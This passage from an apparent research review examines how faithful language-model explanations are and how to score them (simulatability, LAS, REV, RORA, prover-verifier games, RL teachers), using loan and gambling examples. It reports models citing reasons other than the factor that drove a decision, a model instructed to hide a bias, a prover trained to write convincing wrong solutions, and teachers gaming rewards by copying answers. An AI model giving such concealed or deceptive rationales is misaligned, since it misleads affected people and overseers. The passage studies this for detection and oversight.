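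Wang argues that his standard is fair to language models even if people's own accounts of their choices are also unreliable, because psychologists treat those accounts as data that need checking too. He accepts that a text can count as an explanation for some practical purposes simply because it helps the reader. His standard applies to scientific claims about why people decided as they did, and it seems right for those. It is less helpful on how much evidence would be enough, because he deliberately sets no thresholds.

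### Swapping explanations between models

Wang lists several tests that could support a stronger claim, including swapping explanations and checking whether a model can recover a known rule from artificial data. Zhu and colleagues ran a version of each, but Wang's discussion of the gambling study doesn't cover either.

For the swap, they took the explanations the model wrote before and after training and removed the final predictions. Then they gave each version of the model the other's explanations and had it finish with its own prediction.

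| Model making the prediction | Error with its own explanation | Error with the other's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| After training | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The untrained model gets about 88% of the benefit of training from reading the trained model's explanations. The trained model, given the untrained model's explanations, predicts as badly as the untrained model did. The gambling model's predictions therefore depend heavily on the explanation it reads. It evidently did not learn to predict well regardless of the explanation, in the way a loan model could learn to refuse the right applicants whatever it had written beforehand.

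The test also counts against the weakest of Wang's rivals, the predictor without reasons. Zhu and colleagues had the two fine-tuned models, which predict just as well, write explanations before predicting, then gave those explanations to the untrained model. Its errors were 0.0785 and 0.0728, so the explanations did not help.

The predictor with a narrator is harder to rule out. The fine-tuned models had no practice at explaining and wrote their explanations before making a prediction, whereas a narrator would already have the prediction. It could write that most people will choose the higher average payoff but a sizeable minority will prefer the sure $27, and a reader could guess about 70% from that sentence whether or not the theory behind it is right. The trained model may write sentences like this too. Zhu and colleagues found five types of reasoning in its explanations, and one of them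 is reaching a final prediction, so deleting the figures at the end may not have removed the answer from the text, which would be a form of label leakage.

A fairer comparison would give a narrator the fine-tuned model's predictions and ask it for reasons. Researchers would then take the narrator's explanations and the trained model's, delete every statement about how many people choose each option, and test which set helps the untrained model more. If the trained model's explanations won clearly, Wang's second requirement would be much closer to being met. Even then, we would learn how the model predicts choices, which may differ from how people make them.

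### Artificial choices with a known cause

Artificial data avoid this difficulty because the researcher knows what produced the choices. Zhu and colleagues replaced the human shares with shares generated by a simple rule, under which everyone chooses B if it has the higher expected value, no one does if it has the lower one, and half do if the two are equal. The explanations soon focused on computing and comparing expected values, so the model had not simply learned to give the same psychological explanations whatever the data.

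Expected value was an easy rule to recover, though, since the model was already computing it. The explanations also mentioned causes that had nothing to do with the data. Risk aversion was the second most common mechanism, and the list also included herd behavior and the bandwagon effect, although no people had made the choices. The model seems to have been finding psychological reasons for the unanimous choices that the rule produced.

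Another experiment used a less familiar rule, in which the share of imaginary people choosing each option depended only on how many possible outcomes it had. If one option had a single outcome and the other had two, two-thirds chose the simpler one, whatever the payoffs or probabilities. The model learned to predict these choices very well, and its reward for accuracy rose toward 0.97 out of 1. Its explanations mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the mechanisms they named, still behind several that played no part in the choices.

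Zhu and colleagues suggest that the instructions were partly responsible, since they still described the task as explaining human choices. This is plausible, but a bank could have the same problem, because instructions to explain lending decisions would suggest the usual reasons for refusing a loan just as strongly.

They also trained the model on shares drawn at random, which left nothing to explain. The model learned to predict 50% every time, and its explanations degenerated into gibberish in several languages. If the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a constant prediction of 50% earns an average reward of 0.75. No explanation can help the model do better, so the reward doesn't favor sensible explanations over gibberish.

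These experiments give Wang part of what he asks for, because the explanations depend on the structure of the data and the model uses them. But the experiments also show that a model can predict choices very well while mostly giving reasons that had no influence on those choices. So an explanation of the $27 gamble that mentions risk aversion is a hypothesis about the people who chose, and the diagnostic gambles that would test it have not yet been run.

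### When the real reason is missing from the record

The complexity experiment is like explaining a bank's decisions when its officers had a reason they didn't write down. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on recorded mortgage decisions from a large public dataset. The model first learned from a stronger model's examples. It then practised writing its reasoning, an explanation and a decision, in that order, and was rewarded when its decision matched the lender's. Its F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 0.897, compared with 0.723 before this training and 0.730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

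Cheng and colleagues also asked loan professionals to compare the trained model's explanations with the untrained model's. They rated the trained model higher for relevance to risk, for the appropriateness of its decision and for how well it explained that decision. These are good results for a method that needs no human-written explanations. But a higher F1 means closer agreement with the lenders, so if the lenders treated some applicants unfairly, the model is rewarded for doing the same. The ratings wouldn't reveal this, because an explanation that cites a borrower's debts looks relevant whether or not the debts determined the decision.

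Training most often reinforces the reasons the model already gives most often, and these tend to be the respectable ones. Suppose the officers at our bank turned down applicants with modest debts because of their district. In 12 attempts at one of these files, the model refuses ten times citing a short job history, refuses once citing the district, and approves once. All 11 refusals match the officers' decision and get the same advantage, about +0.08, so training reinforces the text about job history ten times as often. A model that rarely cites an applicant's district at the start of training will keep citing other reasons. More files would not correct this, just as they would not correct the Monday explanation.

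There is good evidence that language models sometimes base a decision on one factor and cite another, even without training on a bank's records. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and looked for attributes that changed the decision but seldom appeared among the model's stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the refusal but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it, and it cited religion in neither.

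Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. In the cases where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. All the hidden gender and race biases that Arcuschin and colleagues report in their main results favored women and minorities, which one would not expect a model to learn from a discriminatory bank. They also did not train any model on biased decisions, so the study doesn't measure how often such training leads to false reasons. It does suggest that a model could give false reasons without learning to do so from the bank's decisions.

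This kind of explanation could also pass the swapping test. A reader who sees the word "insurmountable" will predict a refusal and usually be right, even though religion tipped the decision. Comparing pairs of applications is more informative because it doesn't rely on the explanation's wording. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favor certain applicants and hide this, their method detected the bias in 85% of cases. It can still miss a factor that no person or model suggests varying.

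In the United States these differences have legal consequences. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons, and that these must reflect the real basis of the decision. They warn that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a lender that reports a good score should also justify its choice of measure.

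The bank can't rerun an officer's old decisions with a different district on the form, so it has to look for bias in the records. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) uses a test that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender's loans to one group are systematically more profitable than its loans to others, the lender probably charged that group too much for the risk. The test requires loan outcomes as well as decisions, and a refused applicant has no repayment history.

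## Scoring an explanation by how well a reader predicts the decision

When Zhu and colleagues gave the trained gambling model's explanations to the untrained model, the untrained model's predictions improved greatly. The same test can score explanations in general. A *reader model*, whose only task is to predict the decision, predicts it for each case with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the prediction, it gets no reward, however well written it is.

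Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a central purpose of explaining behavior is to help others understand the reasoning behind it. Someone who understands the reasoning should be able to predict the behavior. At the time, researchers usually scored an explanation by how many phrases it shared with a human-written one. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, but the model chooses B. The human-written explanation argues for A, so a model explanation that also argues for A will score higher than one that argues for B, even though it can't be the model's reason for choosing B. Scoring by prediction avoids this problem. It also doesn't need a human-written explanation, so it can be used on records that have none, such as a bank's files.

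The score is simulatability, the gain in the reader's accuracy:

$$\text{Acc}(\hat y\mid x,\hat e)-\text{Acc}(\hat y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the case, *ê* is the model's explanation and *ŷ* is the model's decision. If the reader correctly predicts 60 of 100 loan decisions from the application forms alone and 75 when it also has the explanations, simulatability is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the form-only accuracy matters because many decisions are easy to predict from the form. It also means that an excellent explanation of an obvious refusal adds nothing to the score, since the reader was already right.

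### The model's decision or the correct one

Hase and colleagues' reader predicts what the model decided. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, have the reader predict the correct label instead. They did this because they were adding noise to the models' inputs, which often made the outputs too garbled for any reader to predict. One of them scored 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time.

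The two versions give different scores when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the loan model approves an application that the officer refused, and explains that the applicant has held the same job for ten years. The explanation makes a reader more likely to predict "approve", which raises its score if the reader is predicting the model's decision and lowers it if the reader is predicting the officer's. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score against correct labels can come from bad explanations or from bad decisions. In their tests on commonsense questions from CoS-E, human-written explanations raised the reader's accuracy by 19 points. Explanations from a model that chose an answer and then explained it lowered accuracy by 6 points, and those from a model trained only to explain lowered it by 13. As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, some of these losses probably come from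 good arguments for wrong answers.

A bank that has only decision labels would naturally score an explanation by how well a reader predicts the label from it, because this tests whether the explanation leads to the officer's decision. This is the wrong test of faithfulness, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave against judging explanations by correct answers.

### When the explanation gives the decision away

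With the closing word "Refuse" removed from each of the three loan explanations, the text about "the standard" still makes the decision certain, the one about debt makes a refusal very likely, and the one about Monday barely helps a reader predict the decision. The text about "the standard" therefore scores highest on simulatability, as it did when the reward was the probability of the right answer. The same label leakage inflated the results for human-written explanations in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

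Most human-written explanations leak. Hase and colleagues' reader, a T5 model, could tell the decision from the explanation alone for about 85% of CoS-E and 97% of e-SNLI. (They used an earlier version of CoS-E with three answer options instead of five and better explanations, so the 85% isn't comparable with the 43% that people managed in Sun and colleagues' study.)

Their remedy, *leakage-adjusted simulatability* or LAS, has the reader predict each decision three times: from the case and the explanation together, from the case alone, and from the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader predicts correctly from it alone. LAS is the average of the gains in the two groups:

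$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1),\qquad \text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\big(\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\big)$$

Here *k*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if explanation *i* leaks and 0 if it doesn't, *n*<sub>k</sub> is the size of the group, and 𝟙 is 1 if the reader predicts correctly from what is to the right of the bar and 0 otherwise. Suppose a loan model writes 100 explanations and 80 of them leak.

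| Explanations | Number | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 100% | +40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 60% | 55% | −5 |
| All | 100 | 60% | 91% | +31 |

Raw simulatability is +31 points, while LAS is (40 − 5)/2, or +17.5. LAS stops the model from raising its score just by leaking more often. If 95 of the explanations leaked and the changes within each group stayed the same, raw simulatability would rise to almost +38, but LAS would still be +17.5.

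However, LAS is well above zero here even though the non-leaking explanations made the reader's predictions worse. The positive score comes entirely from the leaking group, where the argument about debt and the formula about "the standard" count equally. LAS is also unstable when only a few explanations don't leak. If 99 explanations leak, with a gain of 40 points, and one doesn't leak, LAS is +70, +20 or −30, depending on whether that one explanation corrected the reader, made no difference or misled it. If all of them leak, LAS is undefined.

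These problems appeared in Hase and colleagues' experiments. The reader predicted 99.97% of one model's decisions on e-SNLI from the model's explanations. That model's LAS was 4.34, almost the same as the 4.31 for human-written explanations, but the margin of error was about 4 points either way. Another model's LAS was −15.8 in one training run and −5.6 and −4.7 in two others. When Hase and colleagues replaced the T5 reader with RoBERTa-Large, the score for human-written explanations fell from 4.31 to −1.09. The margin of error for the lower score includes zero, so it isn't clear that the human explanations helped that reader.

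### How well LAS matches people

Three members of Hase's team took T5's place as the reader on 600 cases. Their judgements of which explanations leaked had a rank correlation of 0.53 with T5's, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order and 0 no relationship. Each explanation also scored +1 if it turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. The correlation between people's scores and T5's was only 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that scored +1 with T5, only 50 scored +1 with people and 104 scored 0. A typical reason was that people could already predict the decision from the case.

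When researchers compare two systems over thousands of cases, many such errors cancel out. A training reward has to score each explanation separately, so the correlation of 0.29 is a more serious problem for training. The errors about leakage also run mostly in one direction. T5 put 214 of the 600 explanations in the non-leaking group, which LAS is supposed to keep free of leaks, but people could tell the decision from 87 of them.

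Hase and colleagues also collected 902 quality ratings from crowdworkers, who scored explanations from 1 to 5 for how well they explained why someone had picked an answer. The ratings rose with leakage but not with LAS. Explanations that leaked averaged 2.58 on the commonsense questions, compared with 2.44 for the others, and 3.21 on e-SNLI, compared with 3.02. The differences are small but statistically significant, and they appeared even though the researchers had instructed workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer.

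Good explanations tend to reveal the decision, so this doesn't necessarily show that people are easily pleased by a text that tells them the answer. The loan explanation about debt lets a reader guess the outcome because it gives good reasons for refusing. If nobody could guess the decision from an explanation, it probably wouldn't explain much. Hase and colleagues say explicitly that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad. A reward that removed all leakage would push the loan model toward vague remarks about the applicant's finances, or toward arguing both sides.

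Researchers still disagree about how to treat explanations that give away the decision. *READER* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated text that gives reasons for its verdicts. A simple classifier could still predict the verdicts from the explanations when the words "AI" and "HUMAN" were missing. The paper treats this as a strength, whereas LAS would class most of the explanations as leaking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) is stricter. It measures how much the opening of one model's reasoning helps another model solve a problem, but gives no credit when the opening already contains the answer. This is sensible in mathematics, where writing down 104 is clearly different from giving a reason for it, but harder to apply to loans, because "cannot afford the repayments" is partly a reason and partly a verdict.

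### Counting only new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with a bare restatement of the question and its answer. If the question is where to keep personal mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the restatement is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." With *b* for the restatement, *r* for the explanation and *y* for the answer, the score is

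$$\text{REV}=\log p(y\mid r,b)-\log p'(y\mid b)$$

where *p* and *p′* are the probabilities that two readers give the answer, one trained with explanations and the other without. Suppose the restatement alone leads the reader to "refrigerator" with probability 0.5, and adding that cold slows the growth of mold raises this to 0.8. The score is log(0.8/0.5), about 0.47. Repeating the restatement would score 0, and an argument for the cupboard that lowered the probability to 0.3 would score −0.51.

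Chen and colleagues asked crowdworkers about 230 questions from ECQA, each with explanations from four sources. Workers said whether each explanation justified the answer and, if so, how much it added. They ranked human-written explanations first, followed by those from a model that had seen the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. REV gave the same order. LAS and simulatability against the correct label swapped the last two, and both also gave bare restatements quite high scores.

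In another test, Chen and colleagues used 250 explanations that GPT-3 had written for correct answers. A positive REV score agreed with people's judgement that the explanation supported the answer in 80% of cases. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the explanations came from a high-quality collection, so a scorer that always answered "yes" might also agree with people often.

An explanation can get a high REV score for supporting a decision even if the decision is wrong. On one set of commonsense questions, LaMDA, a Google model, answered fewer correctly than GPT-3 (59% against 77%), but its explanations had a higher average REV score (0.99 against 0.92). Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using REV alongside accuracy, and they note that it doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. REV's readers also learn from human-written explanations, which makes it a poor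 fit for methods meant to avoid them.

A more basic problem for the bank is that the restatement would be something like "The bank refuses this application", from which a reader would predict "refuse" with a probability of perhaps 0.99. No explanation could then score more than log(1/0.99), or 0.01, so REV would barely distinguish the argument about debt from the one about Mondays. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes the general objection that an explanation can add almost nothing when the restatement already determines the answer.

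They also found that repeating the question scored 0.436 on REV, more than the 0.284 they measured for ECQA's human-written explanations. This is probably because REV's reader doesn't see the original question. If it reads "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" next to the restatement, it can work out that "refrigerator" is the answer.

### Training the reader to ignore leaks

Jiang and colleagues' own method, RORA, gives the reader the question but trains it not to rely on words that reveal the answer. The method has three steps.

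1. A small, simple model learns to predict the decision from the explanation alone. The words that influence it most across the whole dataset count as leaks. Jiang and colleagues prefer a weak model because it can't follow an argument and has to rely on giveaway words.
2. Another model rewrites those words once for each possible decision, while the recorded decision stays the same. "This application does not meet the standard" might become "This application meets the standard", still with the label "refuse".
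3. The reader trains on all the versions together, with a penalty that pushes it toward a way of predicting that works equally well on each.

With *L*<sup>e</sup> for the reader's loss on version *e* of the data, the training objective in the third step is

$$\sum_e\Big(L^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}L^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

where Φ is the reader and *w* is a multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. The second term is large if changing *w* would improve the reader on one version, which means that the reader isn't yet at its best there. The weight λ needs some care. Jiang and colleagues found that values above 100 made the reader ignore nearly everything, so all the scores fell toward zero. The final score compares this reader with an ordinary one, Θ, that sees only the case:

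$$\text{RORA}=\mathbb E\big[\log p_\Phi(y\mid x,r)-\log p_\Theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Blanking out the words that give away the decision would not be enough, because grammar can reveal them. In "This application ▢ meet the standard", the form "meet" suggests that the missing words are "does not". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models use such clues.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several facts to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its human-written explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers compared the human-written explanations with deliberately leaky ones and with explanations from four language models. Crowdworkers rated the models' explanations from −1 (doesn't support the answer) to 3 (adds sufficient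 information).

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Gold-label version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 | |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 | |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 | |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 | 2.69 |
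| GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.39 |

Of the four measures, only RORA scores the human-written facts almost the same with and without the answer attached, and well above the answer alone. A score of 0.115 means the explanation multiplies the probability of the right answer by about 1.12 on average. The gold-label version gives "The answer is True" almost three times the score of the facts, and REV gives that sentence the highest score in its column.

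RORA ranks the four language models in the same order as people do, but so does the gold-label version, which makes no correction for leakage, so the matching order is little evidence of whether the correction works. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, against 0.05 for REV, which is a clear improvement but still leaves a lot of disagreement. REV did much better on ECQA, whose questions have more varied answers, and ranked the human-written explanations there well above the leaky ones. LAS ranked the leaky explanations above the human-written ones on ECQA and gave its highest score, 0.506, to bare statements of the answer.

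It is unclear how well RORA would work on loans. The small model would probably use "missed" to predict refusals, since missed payments are a common reason for them, and RORA would then treat a good reason as a leak. The rewriting model might restore the word, because it is also given the case, including the form that records the missed payments. Jiang and colleagues observe that it usually restores words that didn't need replacing, unless they are strongly tied to the label, as "missed" may be.

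Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA doesn't check facts either, and they told the crowdworkers to ignore factual errors. All these measures share this weakness. One of Hase and colleagues' models was asked where John found his old water hose, and explained that a garage is the only place to find old water hoses. This is false, but it helped the T5 reader and earned the maximum score of +1. A loan explanation that included a made-up bankruptcy could also earn credit if the reader didn't check it against the form.

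### Readers that already know the answer

More recent studies often use general language models as readers, with no special training. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed such readers examples of a text classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its decisions on new texts. The explanations helped only slightly. In one test, where the labels were dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth", while another gave only words that counted against the label, such as "professor". The reader's average accuracy was 71.2% with either method.

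Poché and colleagues suspect that the readers mostly classify the texts themselves instead of working out how the classifier behaves. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a reader that always chose the correct class would have predicted 50% of its decisions. On several datasets, readers that knew the names of the classes but had seen none of the classifier's decisions scored above 70%, so they must have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts it got wrong. Explanations helped most with texts whose emotions were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

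Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but rewards explanations that reveal them. When Poché and colleagues renamed the classes "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, a mock explanation that revealed which class was "surgeon" scored higher than every real method. They recommend that any such comparison include a deliberately leaky explanation, several readers, and plenty of the model's mistakes. One of their four readers, Llama-3.1-8B, did not show the small gains that the others did. All four had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at making the decision themselves, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

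### Predicting a different decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, largely avoid the leakage problem by telling the reader the original decision from the start. The reader then predicts what the model will decide in a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Repeating the original decision adds nothing. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

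$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_\text{with}-\text{Acc}_\text{without}}{1-\text{Acc}_\text{without}}$$

If the reader is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the gain is 5 points out of a possible 20, so the score is 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The gains themselves ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points.

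This works well for the three loan explanations. Suppose the model refused the applicant with heavy debts, and the similar case has the same debts but no missed payments and a Tuesday date. The text about "the standard" doesn't help the reader predict the decision. A reader would predict another refusal from the debt explanation but an approval from the Monday explanation. The model's actual decision shows which of these two explanations predicted its behavior better.

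The bank can't put a second case to the officer, but its archive contains many similar applications. Mayne and colleagues also took their similar cases from existing datasets instead of inventing them. A reader could use the explanation of one refusal to predict the recorded decision on a similar application. The result would give some evidence about the bank's practice as a whole, but less about any one officer, since different people may have decided the two applications.

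The score also depends on how a study counts questions the reader declines to answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested readers that could decline to guess the answer to a follow-up question. In one condition, GPT-3.5 read step-by-step explanations that GPT-3.5 had written, and the share of all questions it answered correctly rose from 48% to 71%. But it also attempted 94% of the questions instead of 62%, and its guesses were right 76% of the time with explanations and 77% without. The explanations seem to have made the reader more willing to answer without making its answers more reliable.

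Human readers may respond differently from models. Hase and colleagues found that people were better at predicting people's answers, and models at predicting models' answers, by about 13 points on average. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared types of explanation with GPT-5-mini as the reader and found that step-by-step reasoning helped most. The overall result was the same with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, but the paper does not establish how closely either model's predictions match those people would make.

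## Training explanations to help a model or a person decide

Simulatability scores explanations that already exist. To use a reader's success as a training reward, researchers need the reader to make a prediction for every explanation the model tries, and even a short run produces many. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, scored about 128,000 explanations in one run. A bank's loan officers couldn't read that many, so the reader in training is usually another language model or a program that predicts what people would decide.

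### A solver and a checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, began by training a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarding only correct answers. This made the model much more accurate, but it also led the model to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimized solutions. The decline was steepest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, which are the ones people most need to check.

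The remedy is a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a *verifier*, a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it either a helpful or a deceptive role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the deceptive one. Each round has three steps.

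1. A fresh verifier trains on solutions from earlier rounds, half of them correct, and learns to score the correct ones higher. This requires only the right answers to the problems.
2. A fresh prover trains against this verifier in both roles.
3. The prover's new solutions, including the deceptive ones, join the training data for the next verifier.

Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at that problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

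$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The helpful role calls for correct solutions and the deceptive role for incorrect ones. Suppose four helpful attempts have verifier scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the first and third are correct. The correct attempts earn rewards of 3 and −1, and the incorrect ones earn −1 each. The third attempt earns no more than the incorrect ones, despite being correct, because the verifier gave it a low score.

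About 16,000 judgements by contractors suggest that this works. By the last round, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. In a pilot, they also found that people had more trouble spotting the deceptive prover's mistakes in later rounds, but the ten participants judged the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

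Part of the legibility tax may arise because the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the two, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does so by first training a solver for accuracy, then training a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solutions so that they are easy to check. The rewritten solution doesn't have to describe how the solver found the answer, so this method doesn't ensure that the explanation is faithful.

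The game suits mathematics because a solution with a wrong answer must contain a mistake. But an explanation that carefully weighs a loan application and narrowly favors "approve" may contain no mistake, even if the bank refused the applicant. In that case, the game would reward the prover for writing the explanation only when it was playing its deceptive role, and the verifier would learn to give the explanation a low score.

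### A teacher that already has the answer

Kirchner and colleagues' prover has to solve a problem before explaining it. Cetin and colleagues give their model, the teacher, both the question and a written solution, so it only has to write the explanation that connects them. A second model, the student, reads the question and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on the probability the student assigns to the solution. Even a poor explanation gets an informative score, so the teacher can learn from problems it couldn't solve.

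With *q* for the question, *s* for the solution and *t* for the explanation, the reward for the student's success is

$$r_{\text{SS}}=\operatorname{avg}_k\log p_S(s_k\mid q,t)+\alpha\min_k\log p_S(s_k\mid q,t)$$

where *p*<sub>S</sub> is the student's probability and *k* runs over the tokens of the solution. The second term gives extra weight to the token that the student finds least probable, so that one missing step doesn't disappear in the average.

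On its own, this reward favors a teacher that copies the solution into the explanation. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for text that the student could not have followed. At each token *j* of the explanation they compare the teacher's probabilities, which depend on the solution, with those of the student, which has only the question and the explanation so far:

$$r_{\text{KL}}=\operatorname{avg}_j D_j+\alpha\max_j D_j,\qquad D_j=\text{KL}\big(p_T(t_j\mid q,s,t_{<j})\,\big\|\,p_S(t_j\mid q,t_{<j})\big)$$

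The total reward is *r*<sub>SS</sub> − λ*r*<sub>KL</sub>, with λ = 3 and α = 0.01. If the teacher suddenly writes the final number, *D*<sub>j</sub> is large there because the student gives that number a low probability. *D*<sub>j</sub> is smaller if the teacher does the multiplication first, since the number is then predictable. The maximum in *r*<sub>KL</sub> penalizes even a single jump in a long explanation, like the pasted-in answers of Phan and colleagues' guide.

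To test the explanations, Cetin and colleagues trained new students on them and gave those students new problems without any explanation. Leaked answers are less useful on this test than on a simulatability test, because an answer copied from one problem doesn't help with the next. They used about 17,000 problems in mathematics and coding, and a teacher and student with 7 billion parameters each. This training raised the student's average score on three difficult tests from 39.2% to 49.5%. When they removed the penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and the student scored 34.1%, lower than before training. When they kept the penalty but removed the maximum and minimum terms, the explanations grew longer and more repetitive, and the student scored 47.4%.

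With explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger, the student scored 46.6%. The small teacher's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less certain than the effect of the penalty, because on AIME, one of the three tests, the lead is only one problem out of 30.

The penalty would be much less effective for a bank, because revealing a yes-or-no decision surprises the student very little. Suppose the student assigns "refuse" a probability of one half after reading the form. If the teacher writes "Refuse" in an otherwise unsurprising explanation of 30 tokens, *D*<sub>j</sub> is log 2, or 0.69, at that word. After averaging and weighting, the penalty is about 0.09, but *r*<sub>SS</sub> rises by about 0.70 because the student becomes nearly certain of the decision. The teacher therefore earns more reward by revealing the decision. The bank could raise λ, but this would also discourage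 the teacher from giving a good reason that the student would not have predicted.

### Learning how people decide

Helping a person decide is different from helping another model. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, by Shu, Guo and colleagues, presents HD-RL, a method that learns from decisions people made after reading explanations, so nobody has to write reference explanations for the model to imitate.

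The task was to say whether a person or an AI had written a short social-media post. Shu and colleagues took 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT and had GPT-5.4 write a counterpart to each from a summary. Three language models then wrote hints for 2,712 of the resulting texts, all in the form "Look for...", followed by a feature of the text. The hints never stated a verdict. Shu and colleagues worried that people would accept a verdict without examining the post, and they wanted the hints to send readers back to it. (The instructions for these first hints did include a few examples written by experts.)

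Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions on a public website and were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. They recognized 61.2% of the human-written posts but only 41.2% of the AI-written ones, probably because many hints pointed to informal or emotional language even when an AI had written the post.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely people are to answer "AI" after reading a post and hint. A language model, Qwen 3.6, turns the post and hint into a list of numbers, and five small networks learn to predict decisions from that list. The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions on unseen posts, compared with 60.8% for a simulator without the hints, so it seems to respond to the hints as well as the posts.

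Shu and colleagues compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, which is how often people agreed with the majority answer for their post and hint. This ceiling is too high because the majority is calculated from the same decisions it is supposed to predict. Each pair of post and hint received about four decisions, and even the majority of four coin flips matches 69% of them on average. If every pair had exactly four independent decisions, 72.9% would imply a true ceiling of at most about 67% for new decisions. The simulator's 71.0% is therefore puzzlingly high, and it would be unwise to read it as nearly perfect prediction.

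The reward for a hint is

$$r=\max(1+\log q,\,-5)$$

where *q* is the simulator's probability that a person will answer correctly. A hint with *q* = 0.9 earns 0.89, one with *q* = 0.5 earns 0.31, and one with *q* = 0.1 earns −1.30. The logarithm penalizes hints that would lead nearly everyone to the wrong answer, and the limit of −5 keeps a single extreme prediction from dominating. Shu and colleagues didn't test whether this works better than using *q* itself. Training also penalizes length and drift from the starting model, and it uses GRPO with eight hints per post. The model that writes the hints, another copy of Qwen 3.6, doesn't see the right answer. Only the reward depends on it.

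### The trial with people

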